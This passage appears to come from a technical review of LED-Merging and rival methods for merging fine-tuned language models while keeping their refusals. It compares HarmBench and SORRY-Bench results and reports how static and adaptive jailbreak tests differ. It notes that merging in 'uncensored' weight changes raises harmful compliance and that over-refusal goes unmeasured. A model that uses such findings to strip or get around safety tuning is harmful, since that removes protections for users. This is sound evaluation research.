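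Two other methods appeared too late for the first version of the paper. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) works on whole layers. It uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two sets of changes point in the same direction, to find the layers of a fine-tuned model that deviate from safe behaviour. It then merges only those layers with the corresponding layers of a safety-aligned model and leaves the other fine-tuned layers unchanged.

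*AlignMerge* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) starts with an instruction-tuned model and estimates which directions of weight change affect its alignment. It then searches for merged weights that stay close to the specialists while penalising movement in those directions. This allows partial compromises, whereas LED-Merging either keeps or discards each change. Roy and colleagues tested the method on five model families, including Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B, and report better alignment scores with skills that match or exceed those of the best specialist. The competing methods listed in their abstract include TIES-Merging, SafeMERGE and MergeAlign, but not LED-Merging, so there is no common test to show which of the safety-preserving methods works best.

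### Later results on newer models

Yang and colleagues used LED-Merging as a baseline for their own method, ReasonAny. The team merged a safety-tuned Qwen2.5 model with a DeepSeek-R1-Distill model, which writes out long chains of reasoning before answering. Two of its members, Dongrui Liu and Jing Shao, had also worked on LED-Merging.

With models of 7 billion weights, LED-Merging had a HarmBench rate of 36%, slightly better than Task Arithmetic's 40% but far above the safety parent's 8%. Plain averaging did somewhat better, at 31%. With 14 billion weights, LED-Merging's rate was 35%, against 9% for Task Arithmetic, 10% for plain averaging and 6% for the safety parent. The reasoning parent's rate was 21%, so LED-Merging produced a model less safe than either parent. The loss of safety didn't bring a better GSM8K score either, since LED-Merging scored 76.42% and Task Arithmetic 81.96%.

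ReasonAny kept the HarmBench rate at 8% and 3% in the two tests. Like LED-Merging, it gives each weight to at most one parent, but it selects reasoning weights by the opposite rule, taking those with the smallest gradients. Yang and colleagues chose this rule after adding small parts of the reasoning model's task vector to the base model. Adding the parts at low-gradient weights restored mathematical ability, but adding those at high-gradient weights made performance collapse. If that holds generally, ranking weights by gradient-based importance is a poor way to locate reasoning skill.

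These results count against the claim that LED-Merging works across model families, but the test was limited. Yang and colleagues used a single setting, a ratio of 0.1 and a scaling factor of 1.0, whereas Ma and colleagues tuned both and recommend ratios of at least 0.4 for specialists. A higher ratio for the reasoning model might have improved the merged model's reasoning, but it would hardly have helped with refusals, because the reasoning model would then conflict with more of the safety model's weights. A higher ratio for the safety model might have helped with refusals, but nobody has reported trying it on these models. In the same study, LED-Merging did well on a merge of a medical and a reasoning model, scoring 56.40% on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical research questions, compared with 51.00% for the medical specialist and 49.60% for ReasonAny.

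Elaborate merging methods may not help modern language models. In a broader study, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026) merged sets of up to twelve publicly available fine-tuned models. Task Arithmetic, the oldest and simplest method they tried, was the only one that reliably improved performance, while methods designed to reduce interference usually caused significant drops. The study covered four models from the Llama-3 and Qwen3 families and sixteen benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The researchers didn't test LED-Merging or measure refusals, so their results bear only on how well merging preserves skills.

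Their finding is hard to reconcile with the Llama-3 three-way merge, where Task Arithmetic was by far the weakest method on GSM8K, at 13.12%. The range of scaling factors may be the reason. Ma and colleagues searched from 0.5 to 1.0, but a plain average of three parents corresponds to a factor of one third for each, and Yang and colleagues used 0.3 even for two. Adding three task vectors at half strength or more can move the merged model much further from the base model than averaging would. LED-Merging tolerates large factors better because it applies at most one parent's change to each weight. Trying smaller factors for Task Arithmetic would have taken little work and might have produced a stronger baseline.

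## What explains the safety gain, and how far can it be trusted?

When Ma and colleagues merged Mistral-7B-Instruct with a mathematics model, the merged model fulfilled 16.00% of HarmBench requests, compared with 54.75% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, the safety parent, and 46.00% for the mathematics parent. Only preserving the parents' refusals could not produce a rate below both of theirs, so something else must have lowered it. The best evidence about the cause comes from the paper's ablations, experiments that change or remove one step of the method at a time, which all use this merge.

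### What happens without each step

A dash means that the merged model could no longer follow instructions, so it has no safety score.

| Version | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety parent | 54.75 | 53.11 | 50.19 | 9.74 |
| Mathematics parent | 46.00 | 69.56 | 75.36 | 27.32 |
| LED-Merging, complete | 16.00 | 24.22 | 50.34 | 14.20 |
| Without the disjoint step | 63.00 | 85.33 | 72.93 | 23.18 |
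| Election by the fine-tuned model alone | 58.00 | 83.77 | 54.13 | 13.12 |
| Election by the base model alone | 35.25 | 47.33 | 50.64 | 13.30 |
| Location at random | – | – | 25.58 | 8.66 |
| Location by Wanda | – | – | 39.58 | 11.37 |

The disjoint step makes the largest difference. Without it, the merged model is almost as good at mathematics as the specialist but less safe than either parent. Ma and colleagues attribute this to destructive collisions between safety and mathematics changes. If so, the collisions damaged safety but hardly affected mathematics.

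The disjoint step only deletes changes. If both versions used the same settings, the safer model has only some of the changes in the less safe one, and some of the deleted changes came from the safety model. Deleting mathematics changes that interfered with refusals could explain a return to the safety model's 54.75%, but not why the rate fell a further 39 points.

Changing the election rule barely affected GSM8K but moved the HarmBench rate by up to 42 points. Electing weights by their scores in the base model alone was much safer than using their scores in the fine-tuned model alone. This is odd if the aim is to find the weights behind refusals, since the base model has had no refusal training. The paper is also slightly unclear about what these variants do. In one place it refers to weights that score "low or high" in either model, so the fine-tuned variant may have elected weights that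 score high after fine-tuning and low before it. If so, electing the weights most likely to carry learned refusals gave the least safe result of the three.

Random selection and Wanda produced models too damaged to test, so the location results show that SNIP keeps the model working, but not that it finds safety weights more accurately. Testing the paper's diagnosis of "neuron misidentification" would require a version that selects weights by the size of their changes, the practice the paper criticises, and keeps everything else the same. The ablations don't include that version. They also cover only one merge, and Ma and colleagues report no repeated runs.

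### Sensitivity to the settings

On the same Mistral merge, Ma and colleagues varied the mask ratios. With a safety ratio of 0.1, the HarmBench rate fell to 7.75% and the GSM8K score to 42.38%. With ratios of 0.5 or more, GSM8K reached 53.68%, but the HarmBench rate rose above 25%. They call the range from 0.3 to 0.5 Pareto-optimal, meaning no other setting improves one score without worsening the other. Their example, with both ratios at 0.5, doesn't meet that definition, because the merge in their main results improves on both its HarmBench rate of 18.75% and its GSM8K score of 44.81%.

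The paper also reports results for different scaling factors. Safety factors of 0.7 or more reduced harmful answers but lowered mathematics scores. The best balance was a HarmBench rate of 11% with a GSM8K score of 49.66%. Compared with the main result, the HarmBench rate was five points lower and the GSM8K score was less than one point lower.

The paper names no held-out data for tuning, and the sweeps report scores on HarmBench and GSM8K, the same tests as the main results. If the researchers chose settings by their scores on the test requests, some of the measured safety is luck. The size of that effect is easy to bound. At a true rate of 16%, the standard error on 400 requests is

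$$\sqrt{\frac{0.16\times 0.84}{400}}\approx 0.018,$$

or 1.8 percentage points. If all 144 settings of a two-way search were equally safe and had independent errors, the luckiest would look about five points safer than it is. The real effect should be smaller, because every setting faces the same requests and the errors are therefore correlated. Luck on this scale can't explain the Mistral result. It could easily explain the 2.5-point lead over the untuned Model Stock on the Llama-3 safety-plus-code merge.

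### Why is the merge safer than both parents?

Ma and colleagues attribute the gain to better selection, writing that the method "actively strengthens safety through gradient-informed neuron election". A reasonable version of this argument starts from the fact that instruction tuning teaches a model to refuse some requests and carry out the rest. If the importance scores select the changes behind refusals and omit those that make the model compliant, the merged model could refuse more often than its safety parent. Nobody has shown that the scores separate the changes this way.

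A rival explanation is that the merged model stays close to the base model and is therefore less able to carry out requests. A model that rambles, changes the subject or gives useless instructions gets the same HarmBench score as one that refuses. This explanation is inferred from the published numbers, and no experiment has tested it directly.

Several results fit this explanation. The lowest HarmBench rate in the sweeps came from keeping fewer of the safety model's changes. Ma and colleagues place that setting in a region with mask ratios of 0.3 or lower, which they describe as "prioritizing base model neurons". With a safety ratio of 0.1 and a mathematics ratio of at most 0.3, at least 60% of the weights keep their base values. Mathematics performance also fell, as one would expect when the merged model keeps fewer changes from both the safety and mathematics models. The disjoint step,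 which lowered the HarmBench rate most in the ablations, also works by restoring base values.

Model Stock partly tests whether closeness to the base makes a merge safer, because it pulls the merged model towards the base without trying to locate safety weights. It was second safest on HarmBench in two of the three Llama-3 merges, but in the third, which combined the safety and mathematics models, it was the least safe of the five methods, at 36.00%. Closeness to the base therefore doesn't reliably make a merge safer. In the Llama-2-13B merge of the safety and mathematics models, Model Stock was again second safest, at 20.00%, but its GSM8K score fell to 26.99%, about half the safety parent's. In the other two 13B merges and the Mistral merge, it produced models too damaged for a safety score.

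There are other reasons for doubt. The LED-Merging model built from Mistral solves as many GSM8K problems as its safety parent, and the Llama-3 safety-plus-code merge writes working programs, so neither is obviously broken. Base models also fulfil a fair number of harmful requests. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports a 44% attack success rate for a base model with standard pretraining, on a test designed for base models. *Base LLMs refuse too* found that base models refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for chat models, and that both refused only 3% of harmless ones. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* found that ToxiGen safety scores fell when models were blended back towards their bases. This is consistent with the other results, although producing toxic text is a different failure from fulfilling a harmful request.

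Ma and colleagues don't report the base model's attack success rate, which is the obvious control. Running the same 400 requests on Mistral-7B would take little work. If the base model's rate were around 15%, the merge's low rate would need no special explanation. A rate around 50% would make closeness to the base unlikely to be the main cause and strengthen the case for better selection.

### When a low attack success rate misleads

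Ma and colleagues warn that a broken merge can look safe. Their appendix shows merged models that repeat the prompt's template and add a confused answer, which produces a very low attack success rate. They leave out the safety scores of such models but give no threshold for deciding when a model is too damaged to score. They still report a safety score for the 13B Model Stock merge, which lost half its mathematical ability.

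Yang and colleagues found the same problem in their own comparison. Three of the merging methods they applied to 7-billion-weight Qwen models had seemingly excellent HarmBench rates of 0% to 2%, but scored below 2% on GSM8K. A model that produces incoherent text also gets a low HarmBench rate, because the classifier only flags harmful content.

The LED-Merging result on Llama-3.1-8B is harder to interpret. The merged model had a HarmBench rate of 2%, the same as its safety parent, and a GSM8K score of 56.33%, so it had not collapsed. But on a second safety test, which grades how harmful the answers are on a scale up to 4, it scored 2.93, compared with 0.97 for the safety parent and 1.68 for the reasoning parent. On HarmBench alone, the merged model would have appeared to keep its safety parent's behaviour.

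The LED-Merging evaluation doesn't measure the opposite failure, over-refusal. A model can lower its attack success rate by refusing anything that sounds dangerous, including harmless questions about medicines or locks. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) explains that a harm judge can't detect this because a refusal is safe content, so the judge labels it "safe" even when the request was harmless. In that paper's tests on fine-tuned Gemma models, such a judge usually found less over-refusal than a simple search for refusal phrases did. Mathematics and coding tests would reveal a model that refuses everything, but probably not one that refuses harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

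Testing on harmless requests would also help explain the puzzling Mistral merge. If it refuses more than its parents do, it will probably refuse more harmless questions too. If it has become less capable, it should attempt those questions but answer them badly.

### Refusing without recognising harm

A merged model can still refuse harmful requests but lose other abilities that matter for safety. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model, one to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harmfulness and the other to refuse adversarial prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's safeguards. They then merged the two copies using four standard methods.

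The merged models refused 81% to 85% of the adversarial prompts, close to the refusal model's 88.0%. Their grading accuracy dropped from 77.0% to at most 12.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four levels. They also complied with only 73% to 81% of harmless prompts, compared with 92.9% for the original Gemma model. All four merges would have counted as successes if judged only by attack success rate.

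Choudhary and colleagues attribute the imbalance mainly to the size of the changes. The two task vectors were almost orthogonal, but the refusal model's changes were four to five times larger in every layer, so they determined the sign in 73.5% of conflicts. Retraining the refusal model on as little data as the grading model narrowed the gap but didn't solve the problem. Three of the four methods still scored no higher than 10.5% on grading. The fourth improved slightly, to 20.0%, but refused only 29.2% of the adversarial prompts.

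They didn't test LED-Merging, but they call for someone to do so. Because it ranks weights by importance, the larger task vector wouldn't automatically dominate the merge. But it could run into another problem they found. They identified the attention heads (small units within the attention layers) that each model needed for its task. Every merged model still relied on between 49% and 65% of the heads needed for grading, yet grading failed. Keeping the important parts of a model therefore doesn't guarantee that they still work once the values around them have changed. LED-Merging makes a similar assumption about individual weights, that the important ones will still work if they are kept.

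### Static and adaptive tests

Ma and colleagues use HarmBench and SORRY-Bench as static tests, giving each model the same fixed requests. An adaptive test adjusts the requests to the model being tested. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a separate team, introduced SkillSafe-Bench to compare the two kinds of test on merged models.

One experiment tested 120 merges, each adding either a mathematics skill or an "uncensored" model's changes to one of three aligned models. The merges covered four merging methods and five scaling factors. On 400 HarmBench requests, adding mathematics lowered the attack success rate of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B but raised that of Mistral-7B, which fulfilled 48% of requests before merging. Adding the uncensored model's changes raised the rate for all three models in most settings. The choice of merging method made little difference,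 at most 3.5 points.

That contrasts sharply with the LED-Merging paper, where methods differ by 30 or 40 points on the same parent models. Part of the reason may be that Ma, Shi and colleagues start from a model that already refuses harmful requests. When their method discards a change to a weight, the weight keeps its refusal-trained value, whereas in LED-Merging it reverts to the base model's value.

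The apparent safety benefit of adding mathematics was largely an effect of scoring. Most of it came from requests for copyrighted text, which were 13 of 50 randomly sampled requests. The judge models often counted answers to these as harmful, but HarmBench's official check, which looks for verbatim copying, found no violations in the rechecked answers. LED-Merging's scores also come from a classifier, and the paper doesn't break them down by category. If about a quarter of the requests concern copyright, the scoring could explain at most about 26 points of the Mistral merge's 39-point improvement over its safety parent. It could explain all of the Llama-3 safety-plus-code merge's improvement, which is 27 requests.

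Adaptive tests revealed differences between models that had looked similar in static tests. The Qwen merges with mathematics fulfilled 10% to 24% of the 50 sampled requests in static tests and 28% to 38% in adaptive tests, while the corresponding Llama merges stayed at 12% or below. Ma, Shi and colleagues had planned to report a uniform gap between static and adaptive scores if they found one. The gap varied, so they concluded that a static score doesn't predict robustness. They also ran a stronger set of attacks, adding three more models, and the results supported this conclusion. A Gemma-2-9B merge had the lowest static rate, 2%, but fulfilled 60% of requests under attack. The unmerged Gemma model fulfilled 64%, so the merge had inherited the weakness.

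Ma, Shi and colleagues list LED-Merging among the safety-preserving methods that have been evaluated only with static tests. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that real deployment needs further safeguards against adaptive attacks aimed at the disjoint regions of a merged model. The closest available evidence comes from SkillSafe-Bench's tests of SafeMERGE, the layer-based method. When the researchers merged Qwen with an uncensored model, SafeMERGE cut the static rate from 46% to about 17%, slightly below the unmerged model's 20%. Under the stronger attacks, its rate was 74%, about the same as the unmerged model's 76%.
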